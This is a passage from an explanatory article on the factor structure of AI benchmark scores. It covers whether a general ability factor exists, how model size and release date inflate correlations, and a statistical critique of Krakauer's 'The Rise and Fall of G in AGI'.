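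**Comparing models from the same period.** Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window, which requires no assumption about the shape of the trend. This leaves fewer models and a narrower range of ability, so correlations can fall for the reasons above even if release date had no effect on them. The window also has to be short. When Zhu divided 409 model settings into a weaker and a stronger group, the groups' median release dates were only six months apart, but their average scores on an overall index were 13.7 and 37.1. The comparison also doesn't remove the effect of size, because small and large models come out in the same month.

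Researchers can allow for model size by predicting each benchmark score from parameter count, usually with an S-shaped curve, and correlating the differences between actual and predicted scores. This removes the ability that models gained by being larger, but not the effects of better data and longer training, which parameter count does not measure. Size can also predict a particular score poorly. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than one with 3 billion on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Researchers cannot fit these curves for most frontier models, because developers rarely publish their parameter counts.

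### Kearns's study of model size

The most detailed attempt to separate size from ability is Kearns's master's thesis at Oxford. It uses scores from the second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard for 4,395 models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores cover 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, reading facts from a table and keeping track of objects as people swap them.

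The 171 rank correlations between the subtasks averaged 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects. The lowest was 0.11, between judging whether sports statements are plausible and working out who is lying. All 171 were positive, so the battery had a positive manifold by the strict definition. Kearns did not remove near-duplicate models, as Ilić and Gignac had, so the number of independent models is probably far below 4,395.

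Kearns then fitted a size curve to each subtask:

$$\text{expected score} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\log \text{size}\,-\,b)}}$$

The constant c is the score from pure guessing, b sets the size at which scores start to climb, and a sets how steeply they climb. Size explained from 12% of the variance in scores (for working out who is lying) to 52% (for picking the funniest misspelling of a name). Removing the curves lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and made some correlations slightly negative, so the strict positive manifold no longer held, though most of the correlation remained.

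Kearns's main claim is that the dominant factor in such data is a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns therefore proposed the "structured capabilities model", a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and the abilities influence the scores. It also stretches the scores near the ends of the scale, much as the logit transform does. With this model, Kearns found two large factors and a smaller one instead of a single dominant factor.

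Kearns interprets the three factors as simple counting and parsing, which improves first as models grow; reasoning and a feel for meaning, which improves later; and multi-step tracking, found mostly in the largest models. He concludes that the single dominant factor was illusory.

His own results do not support that conclusion very well, because he also fitted a statistical model that stretched the scores but left size out:

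| Scores | Is size included? | Shares of the largest factors | Misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Stretched | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Stretched | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Stretching the scores is enough to split the dominant factor, and also correcting for size changes almost nothing. Zhu originally attributed the drop from 72% to 41% to the correction for size, but later called that interpretation mistaken. Size still explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the differences between models on the new factors.

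Adding size had mixed effects on fit. The fit became slightly worse on RMSEA and two similar measures, although all the versions were acceptable by the usual standards. It improved on AIC and BIC, which get better as a statistical model makes the data more probable and worse with each quantity it has to estimate. For the stretched scores, AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743. This shows that an AI model's size helps to account for its scores, as the size curves had already shown, but not that AI models lack a general ability.

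Kearns also tested how well each method predicted scores. For one subtask at a time, he fitted each method to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and predicted the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. His method beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in average error came from a single subtask, which involved working out when someone could have been somewhere. The two methods also differed in whether they used stretched scores, so even a clear win for his method would not have shown that including size was the reason.

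The poor result for size alone may be the most informative. If a general factor were only a proxy for parameter count, parameter count should have predicted about as well as abilities estimated from other subtasks, but its error was about three times that of Kearns's method.

### Whether size is a nuisance or the source of the ability

Kearns treats model size as a nuisance. A study of ability is supposed to uncover something we can't observe directly, so a factor that mostly reproduces a published parameter count adds little. Methods developed for human tests don't adjust for size because people have no equivalent design setting. On this view, if scores on two benchmarks correlate only because larger models do better on both, the correlation doesn't show that the benchmarks measure anything in common.

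The opposing view is that training a larger model may give it a real general ability that helps with many tasks, in which case adjusting for size removes part of the ability being studied. Testing children of different ages poses a similar problem. Psychologists compare each child with others of the same age because age differences would otherwise inflate the correlations between tests. But this adjustment also removes the real difference in general ability between a typical ten-year-old and a typical five-year-old.

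Kearns's averages fit this second view well. Suppose every subtask has a loading of 0.8 on one general ability, and size explains half of the variance in that ability. The subtasks then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Size explains 32% of the variance in each subtask, and holding size constant lowers the correlation to 0.47. Kearns found a correlation of 0.64 before adjustment and 0.48 after it, and size explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor.

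However, the same figures would appear if size improved each subtask separately and something unrelated to size, such as better training data, connected the subtasks. Correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Kearns accepts that his results do not establish causes. One equally strong general ability cannot be the full explanation either, because it would leave every adjusted correlation positive, and a few of Kearns's were negative. Ilić and Gignac's general factor also rose with parameter count, but according to Kearns, size explained only a quarter of the factor's variance.

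Adjusting for model size and release date is more informative when the correlation remains afterward. If benchmarks still correlate among models of the same size and date, those two variables cannot fully explain the correlation, provided the adjustment captured the trend properly. If the correlation disappears, the benchmarks may have shared only the trend, or the trend may itself have been the growth of a general ability.

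Researchers should publish the correlations before and after adjustment, with the range of release dates and model sizes behind each pair, because the two sets have different uses. The unadjusted correlations are the ones to use for predicting whether next year's models will improve at coding as well as mathematics. The adjusted ones are more useful to a company that is choosing between two similar models released in the same month and wants to know whether the one better at mathematics is likely to be better at coding too.

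## What an all-positive table says about a general factor

Studies that find a positive manifold in AI models usually also report a general factor, often as a further discovery, although it partly follows mathematically from the positive correlations. When every correlation is positive, the first principal component must have positive weights, and its size depends largely on the average correlation. The signs alone aren't enough to show whether one factor can explain the scores.

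### Why the first component has only positive weights

Arithmetic, reading and coding, the three invented benchmarks, have this correlation table:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.85 & 0.57\\ 0.85 & 1 & 0.70\\ 0.57 & 0.70 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the squares of a component's weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of the standardised scores has a variance of

$$V = 1 + 2\,(0.85\,w_1w_2 + 0.57\,w_1w_3 + 0.70\,w_2w_3)$$

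The first component uses the weights that make V as large as possible. Here they are 0.58, 0.61 and 0.54, which give V = 2.42. The total variance of three standardised benchmarks is 3, so the component captures 81% of it. If we change the coding weight to −0.54, two of the three products become negative and V drops to about 0.8.

The same reasoning applies to any all-positive table. Suppose someone proposes weights with mixed signs. Making them all positive leaves their squares unchanged and turns every negative product into a positive one, so V rises, and the mixed weights cannot have been the best. A weight of zero can't be best either, because raising it slightly adds more through the correlations than it costs elsewhere. This is a case of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a general result about tables of positive numbers. (Software sometimes prints all the weights as negative. That is the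 same component, since its overall sign is arbitrary.)

If a study has already found that all correlations are positive, positive weights on the first component are therefore no extra evidence. The later components must have weights of both signs, because if you multiply the weights of any two components benchmark by benchmark, the products must add up to zero. Kearns notes that, of five components of his BIG-Bench Hard scores, only the first had positive weights on every subtask, which was to be expected because all 171 correlations were positive.

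The theorem does not work in reverse, because the first component can have all-positive weights even when some correlations are negative. If the correlations among three benchmarks are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.1, the first component still has positive weights (0.73, 0.49 and 0.49) and captures 60% of the variance. A study that reports the first component therefore needs to publish the correlations too.

### How large the first component has to be

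We can find a minimum for the first component's share by giving all K benchmarks the same weight, 1/√K. Each pair then adds 2r/K to the variance, and there are K(K−1)/2 pairs, so with an average correlation of r̄ the variance of the sum is

$$V_{\text{equal}} = 1 + (K-1)\,\bar r$$

The first component has the largest variance of any such sum, so it must do at least as well. Dividing by the total variance, K, gives

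$$\text{share of the first component} \;\ge\; \frac{1+(K-1)\,\bar r}{K} \;=\; \bar r + \frac{1-\bar r}{K}$$

The share equals this minimum when all the correlations are the same, and is often close to it when they differ. In the invented table, the minimum is 80.4% and the actual share is 80.7%.

The last term makes small batteries look more unified. With an average correlation of 0.5, the minimum share is 62.5% for 4 benchmarks, 54% for 12 and 51% for 44. So a study with 4 benchmarks and a share of 62% may have found weaker correlations than one with 12 benchmarks and a share of 55%. Comparing the studies' average correlations avoids this problem.

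Components and factors aren't directly comparable either. Suppose every benchmark has a loading of 0.71 on a single general factor, so that all the correlations between benchmarks are 0.5. The factor explains 50% of the variance however many benchmarks there are, because its share is the average squared loading. With four benchmarks, the first component explains 62.5%, because it is a sum of the scores and so includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark.

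The gap can be large. Ilić and Gignac reported that their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, but with 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the first component of the same table must account for at least 75%. The 72% that Kearns gives for his dominant factor is a share of a different total, which excludes the variance specific to each subtask.

The minimum can also expose inconsistencies. Kearns reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 among 19 subtasks, so the variance of the first component of that table must be at least 1 + 18 × 0.64 = 12.5. He reports 11.70, which can't come from the same full table. He may have calculated it from Pearson correlations, which could be lower on average. The discrepancy doesn't affect his main results, but it is a reason to report which correlations were used to calculate a component.

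### One factor is a stronger claim than all-positive signs

If a single factor explains all the correlations in a table, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{12} = \lambda_1\lambda_2$$

This already rules out some all-positive tables of three benchmarks. The square of reading's loading would have to equal reading's correlation with arithmetic times its correlation with coding, divided by the correlation between arithmetic and coding. In the invented table, that is slightly more than 1, so the factor would have to explain more than 100% of the variance in reading. With only five models, sampling error could easily produce this.

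Most all-positive tables of three benchmarks fit one factor perfectly, though, because there are three loadings to choose and only three correlations to match. A real test needs a fourth benchmark. With four, the correlations form three products that use each benchmark once, and under one factor each product contains all four loadings:

$$r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23} = \lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$$

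Spearman developed this into a test, known as the tetrad test. The two tables below are all positive, but only one of them passes.

| | r₁₂ | r₁₃ | r₁₄ | r₂₃ | r₂₄ | r₃₄ | r₁₂r₃₄ | r₁₃r₂₄ | r₁₄r₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fails | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The first table comes from loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In the second, benchmarks 1 and 2 could be mathematics tests and 3 and 4 writing tests, with higher correlations within each subject than between them. Both tables have an average correlation of 0.56 and a first component that captures 67% of the variance, so those two figures alone can't distinguish the two batteries.

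The products don't match exactly in real data. For classics, French, English and mathematics in Spearman's 1904 table, they are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is close for a small group of schoolboys. A battery of 12 benchmarks contains 495 groups of four, so researchers today usually fit a one-factor model to the whole table and measure how far its predicted correlations are from the observed ones. The model did not fit Ilić and Gignac's 66 positive correlations well. Even when the model fits, the correlations can have other explanations, including Godfrey Thomson's, in which tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

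### Choosing the number of factors

If one factor isn't enough, researchers must decide how many to use, and the common rules can give very different numbers. One popular rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. The eigenvalue is the component's variance, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 captures less variance than a single benchmark contributes.

This rule doesn't account for chance. If 60 models took 44 unrelated benchmarks, random error alone would push roughly 18 of the 44 eigenvalues above 1, and the largest would usually be above 3. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed a score table of this size in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (earlier titled *IQ Test for LLMs*). They settled on eight factors by combining the eigenvalue rule with a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance.

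Parallel analysis allows for chance. Researchers generate many tables of unrelated random scores, each the same size as their own table, and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables. Kearns used this method to keep five factors for the raw scores, and it suggested six after he removed the effect of model size. But in his final statistical model, two of the five factors explained very little.

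This is probably because his sample is so large. With 4,395 models and 19 subtasks, the largest random eigenvalue is only about 1.1, so even a minor factor can exceed it. With 100 models it would be about 2. Many of the 4,395 models are near-duplicates, so the method probably set the threshold too low. Even with independent models, the method would show only that a factor is unlikely to be noise, not that it is important.

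Parallel analysis can also miss a real factor. In the table that fails the tetrad test, the four eigenvalues are 2.68, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.20. The eigenvalue rule keeps only one factor. Parallel analysis does too if it compares components, because the second-largest random eigenvalue is almost always above 0.92. Both methods miss the split between mathematics and writing because the general tendency accounts for so much of the variance. A version of parallel analysis that compares only shared variance would be more likely to find the split.

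This matters for the best-known recent result in favour of one factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and parallel analysis suggested one factor. The loadings run from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Their average square is 0.75, so the 75% that the study reports is a factor's share of the variance. The first component's share would be at least 77%, which leaves at most 2.3 of the 10 units of variance for the other nine components. The second component would need about 1.3 units, more than half of what remains, to exceed its counterpart in the random tables. The result is therefore good evidence of a large general factor but weaker evidence that there are no smaller ones.

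Other methods measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) chose three factors using the Hull method, which finds the point after which extra factors improve the fit too little to justify the added complexity. A plot of the eigenvalues suggested three or four, and a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable each number of factors is, also favoured three.

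But the best of the factor models compared can still fit badly. The usual cut-offs that Kearns lists for an acceptable statistical model include a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.10. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one that assumes no correlations, and RMSEA measures the remaining misfit, allowing for the model's complexity. The three-factor solution of Burnell and colleagues had a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. They attributed the poor fit to the small sample, which is reasonable with 29 AI models and 27 tasks, but it also means that the data can't confirm the three factors.

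With thousands of models, researchers can compare structures. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Cartography* for more than 4,000 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They repeatedly drew samples of questions and fitted six structures to each sample. In the table below, AUC measures how well a structure predicts held-back answers. It is the chance that the structure gives a higher probability to a correct answer than to an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.50.

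| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that influences six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor alongside six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

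The most flexible structure has the lowest RMSEA but predicts new answers poorly, which suggests that it has fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues rejected a general factor on its own and preferred a structure that combines a general factor with unrelated benchmark factors. The evidence against a single factor is clear but not overwhelming, since its RMSEA of 0.06 counts as excellent by the usual standards. Six unrelated factors predict answers as well as the preferred structure does, probably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to predict well. The main evidence for a general factor is therefore the drop in RMSEA from 0.09 to 0.05 when one is added.

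A good fit also doesn't prove that the factors mean what their names suggest. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well. So questions from the same benchmark must have less in common than the labels imply, and questions from different benchmarks must have more in common.

### Why subtracting the first component leaves negative correlations

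Researchers sometimes subtract the first component from the scores and look at the remaining correlations for signs that models specialise. The subtraction itself produces negative correlations, as controlling for a battery's average does, so a negative correlation between the remainders for mathematics and writing does not by itself show that models gain one skill at the expense of the other.

Suppose the K benchmarks have equal weights, so that subtracting the component means subtracting each model's average standardised score. Each model's remainders then add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero too. We can write that variance in terms of the variance of each remainder, v, and the average covariance between two remainders, c:

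$$0 = K v + K(K-1)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

If the remainders have equal variances, c/v is their average correlation. It is −0.50 for three benchmarks, −0.33 for four, −0.14 for eight and −0.09 for 12. These values are approximate if the weights or variances are unequal. In the invented table, the three correlations between remainders are −0.09, −0.78 and −0.55, which average −0.47.

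This can happen without specialisation. If each score is a model's general ability plus luck, and the luck is separate on each benchmark, then a model that is lucky in mathematics has a higher average. Subtracting that average makes its other scores look worse.

Evidence of specialisation comes instead from a pattern of positive correlations within subjects and negative ones between them, as the two tables from the tetrad test show. Only a general factor connects the benchmarks in the first table, yet all six remaining correlations are negative, from −0.18 to −0.39, with an average of −0.33. The average is the same in the second table, where the subjects do form groups, but the two mathematics benchmarks still correlate at 0.39, as do the two writing benchmarks, while the four correlations between subjects are −0.70. A researcher who finds this pattern should check that it is stronger than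 a one-factor table of the same size would produce.

Subtracting a factor avoids most of the problem. If we subtract the product of the two loadings from each correlation in the first table, every remainder is zero.

### Why studies find one, three, five or eight factors

| Study | Models | Battery | How the number was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
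| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eigenvalues above 1; 85% of variance | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Parallel analysis | Five factors, three of them large |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from six benchmarks | Comparing six structures | A general factor and six narrower ones |

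These results conflict less than they appear to. The 2023 study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from the GPT-3 period, but it includes enough detail to show how the population, the battery and the method each affect the count.

The 351 correlations in Burnell and colleagues' data averaged 0.56. Only five were negative, and with 29 models none of the five differs clearly from zero. The largest was −0.25, between judging film reviews and answering law-school admission questions. By the formula above, the first component must capture at least 58% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless reported no dominant factor, because they rotated their three factors so that each task would depend mainly on one of them, which divided the variance into shares of 33%, 31% and 17%. The rotated factors still correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a researcher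 who preferred a general factor could have placed one above them.

The choice of tests in the battery explains one of the three factors. Four of the tests measured language modelling in the narrow sense, such as predicting the next words of a text. These four correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.96, but at only 0.04 to 0.27 with BBQ, a test that involves reasoning about social bias. The 2026 battery of 10 benchmarks has no narrow language modelling tests, so it could not have produced that factor.

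The population of models matters at least as much. Eight of the 29 models had been trained to follow instructions, and these tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. Two versions of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored so far above the rest on the reasoning factor that they account for 78% of the variance in its scores. The smallest instruction-trained OpenAI model accounts for 56% of the variance in scores on the language-modelling factor. These two factors largely describe how three models differed from the other 26, so there is little reason to expect the same factors in a later population.

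The method most likely explains the eight factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, though 44 tasks also leave more room for narrow factors than 10 do. Some of the factors are weak. No task loads above 0.38 on the one labelled social and ethical judgment, so that factor explains at most about 14% of the variance in any task. Maimon and colleagues defend the choice of eight factors with stability checks. Some of the skills merged or disappeared when they used six or seven factors, and all eight came back when they removed 30% of the models at random. The second check is weaker than it sounds, because each sample keeps 70% of the original models.

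They also compared 13 models' scores with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those preferences, while a plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86. Splitting the scores into eight skills may help describe a model's strengths, but it did not improve the prediction of human preferences.

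The cleanest comparison is between Kearns's study and the one by Hardy and colleagues. Both used the same leaderboard, so their different conclusions can't be due much to which models they studied. Kearns analysed total scores on the subtasks of a single benchmark and used the data to work out which subtasks belonged together. Hardy and colleagues analysed single questions from six benchmarks and specified the possible structures in advance. Both studies found that much of the variation was shared and that one factor was not enough to explain the scores.

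The remaining studies differ in population, battery and method at once, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by applying all the rules to the same score table, then repeating this with different models and benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used yet another rule in BenchPress, choosing two factors because that number best predicted hidden scores.

Even if every benchmark in a battery loads highly on a single dominant factor, a new benchmark may not. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI models and compared 10 models' results with their average on standard benchmarks. Overall results on the new tests correlated with that average at 0.86, but results on one test, a set of visual puzzles, correlated with it at only 0.09. With only 10 models, the 95% confidence interval for that second correlation runs from −0.57 to 0.68,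 so the true correlation could be substantial.

### What one index can hide

Even when the general factor is strong, models with the same overall score can differ widely on particular tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale of capability, but Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks and Astra 65%.

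The index had looked more reliable a month earlier. The first round of the test included jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were close on the index, both averaged 65% in that round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But the round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few results could have moved either average by several points.

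A gap of 17 points is compatible with a strong correlation. Suppose that an index correlates at 0.9 with scores on a set of work tasks, and that those scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models. Among models with the same index value, the standard deviation is

$$15 \times \sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 6.5 \text{ points}$$

The difference between two such models has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 9.2 points, so about one pair in 15 would differ by 17 points or more. If the correlation is 0.8, nearly one pair in five would.

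The way researchers calculate an index can also change which models rank highest. Hardy and colleagues ranked the leaderboard's models by their estimated general factor, after adjusting for features such as who submitted them. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

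Separate indices for different kinds of work show some differences between models that an overall index obscures. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164, so a company looking for a programming assistant would have had reason to choose the model with the lower overall score.

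## Checking a published claim: "The Rise and Fall of G in AGI"

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, published in April 2026, brings together most of the claims discussed so far. Krakauer found that all the benchmarks in a set correlated positively with one another and that one component, which he calls G, dominated the scores. He argued that G was strongest around early 2024 and has weakened since, and that it hides specialised abilities that trade off against one another.

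The positive correlations and the dominant component hold up well for a core of five benchmarks. Narrower groups of benchmarks may also exist beneath that component, but the data can't confirm them. The evidence for a rise and fall is much weaker because it comes from comparing groups of three to eight models.

### The score table

The table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Of its 546 cells, 246 (45%) contain a score, though Krakauer gives 42%. MMLU has scores for 30 models and IFEval for only 4.

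Most of the scores come from developers' technical reports. Krakauer also drew on benchmark papers and on Epoch AI's collection, which supplied many of the GPQA Diamond scores. Epoch AI warns that its benchmark correlations rest on relatively few observations and that selection may bias them. The same warning applies here, especially because 34 of the 39 models come from four companies.

Krakauer used only complete cases for the main analyses. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

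| Battery | Pairs | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval | 6 | 22 | 93% |
| These four and GPQA Diamond (the core battery) | 10 | 19 | 90% |
| The core battery and MMLU-Pro | 15 | 9 | 62% |

### The 28 positive correlations

Krakauer's main result is that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks are positive, with an average of 0.82. Elsewhere he refers to 15 positive correlations, which is the number of pairs among six benchmarks. All 14 benchmarks would make 91 pairs, so the main result covers fewer than a third of them. Some of the other correlations can't be measured because Krakauer requires at least five models for each pair, and some benchmarks, such as IFEval, have scores for only four.

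The absence of MMLU-Pro is a bigger problem. It is one of the six benchmarks but not one of the eight, and its correlation with HumanEval is only 0.04. Including it would still have met the strict definition of a positive manifold, because the correlation is above zero. But if the figure comes from the nine models with all six scores, its 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.69, so the true correlation could easily be negative.

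The six-benchmark battery also looks much less unified than the others. If the first component explains 62% of the variance, the 15 correlations between its benchmarks can average at most 0.55. MMLU-Pro may not be the only reason, because going from five benchmarks to six also removes ten of the 19 models.

The result is firmer for the core battery, where every correlation must be at least 0.50. The first component captures 4.50 of the 5 units of variance, leaving 0.50. The correlation between two benchmarks is lowest when they hold all of the leftover variance, 0.25 each, and their leftover parts are perfectly negatively correlated. The component then contributes 0.75 to their correlation and the leftover parts subtract 0.25, which gives 0.50.

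If the 19 models are treated as independent, any correlation above about 0.39 passes the one-sided test, so the whole battery passes the joint test for all-positive correlations. It would still pass if the 19 models were equivalent to only 12 independent ones. The equivalent number may be even lower because models from the same company are related, but the positive manifold in the core battery is probably real.

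### What remains after allowing for release date

Release date explains between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores on each core benchmark. By the formula for a shared trend, these two would correlate at 0.58 even if nothing else connected them. Every other pair in the core battery would correlate at 0.47 or more, so the trend alone would produce a positive manifold.

When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend from the scores, all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In the four-benchmark battery, all six correlations stayed positive and the share fell from 93% to 81%.

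The trend raised the correlations slightly more than Krakauer's comparison suggests. He compares the average correlation of 0.71 after the adjustment with 0.82 before it, but the 0.71 is for the five core benchmarks and the 0.82 is for the eight. Before the adjustment, the first component explained 90% of the variance in the five core benchmarks, which is possible only if their average correlation was between about 0.86 and 0.88. Removing the trend therefore lowered that average by about 0.15, not 0.11.

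The weakest of the ten adjusted correlations, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, is 0.47, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 0.77. It passes the one-sided test if the 19 models count as at least 15 independent ones, and it is harder to be confident of 15 than of 12. Even so, the adjusted correlations are good evidence that the models' steady improvement over time is not the only source of the positive correlations.

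Model size could still be another source. Krakauer could not adjust for it because he had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models.

### The rise and the fall

To see whether G changed, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately. These are his results for the four-benchmark battery:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
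| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The rise from 79% to 92% depends on the three models in the first period. With three models, the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would capture about 72% of the variance on average, so a share of 79% is very weak evidence that the benchmarks are related.

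Krakauer bases the claimed fall mainly on the core battery, where the first component captured 92% of the variance in the period up to March 2024 and 77% in the following six months, with seven models in each period. These shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. A single correlation of 0.90 from seven models has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.99, and one of 0.71 has an interval from −0.09 to 0.95. On Fisher's scale, the two differ by only 0.8 standard errors. An average of ten correlations is less noisy than a single one, but probably not by much when all ten come from the same seven models.

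Krakauer argues that release date cannot explain the fall, because scores show almost no trend within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted about 13 months. He estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 percentage points a year. At that rate, they would rise about 37 points over the earlier period and 17 over the later one. The shared trend therefore adds more to the earlier models' correlations, which would raise the first component's share even if nothing else had changed.

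A narrower range of ability could have a similar effect. The average score rose from 59% in the earlier period to 80% in the later one, so models had less room to differ on the easier benchmarks. If the spread of scores on one benchmark halves, the range formula gives a drop in correlation from 0.90 to about 0.72, which is nearly the whole fall. Krakauer instead attributes the fall to companies adopting different designs and training methods. That may well have happened, but his analysis doesn't measure how similar the models' designs were.

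Krakauer also takes it as confirmation that the share was 77% after he removed the trend from all 19 models. But 14 of those models come from the two periods being compared, seven from each, so this figure combines the supposed peak with the supposed decline and can't show a change between them.

As further evidence, Krakauer tested for sudden changes in the first component's share of the variance. He added models to the four-benchmark battery in order of release and recalculated the share each time. It peaked at 95.5% around the release of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. The test found a significant break (p = 0.004), but the decline after the peak is only 2.2 points. Krakauer warns that successive results share all but one of their models, and that the test doesn't distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden change in structure.

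### The second component

Krakauer suggests that a second component emerged after September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. This component seemed to separate MATH and GPQA Diamond from benchmarks that depend more on recall. His evidence is that the second eigenvalue was 1.88 in the last period, well above the common threshold of 1. But he also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.24 for the first period, which is also above 1.

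Neither eigenvalue can be right. In the last period, the first component captures 64% of 4 units of variance, or 2.56. Adding 1.88 gives 4.44, which is more than the total.

The eigenvalues for the four periods are all too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of AI models. The software probably divided by n when it standardised the scores, as the Python library scikit-learn does, and by n − 1 when it calculated their variances. This mismatch has little effect in large samples, but with three AI models it makes every eigenvalue 50% too large.

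The corrected values are 0.83 for the first period, which is below the threshold, and 1.41 for the last. The 1.41 is still not evidence of a second ability, because unrelated benchmarks would often give a second eigenvalue of about 1.4. Three models can produce at most two components, and four can produce at most three. With four benchmarks and four models, the three nonzero eigenvalues must add up to 4, so they average 1.33 whatever the scores are.

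Krakauer's parallel analysis retains no second component in any of the seven batteries and periods he tested, and he says that the second dimension awaits more data. However, this is only weak evidence against a second component. In the core battery, the second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.48, but all the eigenvalues after the first summed to only 0.50. Only the six-benchmark battery left enough variance for a second component to pass, and its second eigenvalue was 1.49 against a threshold of 1.92.

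Krakauer also cites the participation ratio as a sign of growing complexity, writing that it rose from 1.3 to 1.9 in the core battery as reasoning models arrived. The ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It is 1 when one component captures all the variance and 5 when five components are equally large. But if the first component captures 90% of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9², or about 1.23, which is the value he gives elsewhere for the same 19 models. The 1.9 may be left over from an earlier analysis, since he mentions having added GPQA Diamond scores.

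Krakauer gives more importance to what he calls "the Great Rotation", a 6.4-degree turn in the first component's weights when DeepSeek V3 joined the core battery. He connects it with models handing over procedural work to tools such as code interpreters. The turn is small, since the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.99, and it depends heavily on DeepSeek V3, since leaving that model out of the full sample moves the weights by 5.6 degrees. Krakauer also points out that the benchmarks' designers meant to test models without tools, so the scores can't show what models would do with them.

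### Specialisation beneath the first component

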